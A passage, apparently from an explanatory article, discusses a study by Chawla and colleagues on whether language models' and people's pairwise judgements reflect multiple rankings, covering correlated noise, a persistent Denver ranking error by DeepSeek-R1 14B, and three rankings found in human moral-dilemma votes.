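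But multiple rankings can't explain all the excess shortfalls. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture converged to essentially one ranking, even though the first test had found excess shortfalls. On half-lives, for example, OLMo 3 7B had an excess of nearly eight points and only one ranking. Correlated noise, which Thurstone's full law allows for, could produce shortfalls without a second ranking. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish correlated noise from multiple rankings.

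The factual tasks show that a second ranking needn't represent a second set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Triples that included Denver broke the stronger transitivity condition 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% overall. City size has a correct order, so these are errors, but they are persistent errors about one item, and averaging more judgements from the same model wouldn't remove them.

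The results are only suggestive about people, because a language model learns from millions of authors and often from many annotators, so it could contain several rankings even if each person had only one. Chawla and colleagues did fit the mixture to human votes on the moral dilemmas and found three rankings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The ranking with the largest weight tended to protect children and pregnant women, and the second tended to protect doctors and executives. But the votes came from many people, so the three rankings could belong to three groups or to individuals who switch between rankings.

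Even if people belong to three groups with different rankings, their majority votes needn't form a Condorcet cycle. If 59% of people followed one of those rankings without error, they would win every majority vote, so the majority preferences would be transitive however much everyone else disagreed.
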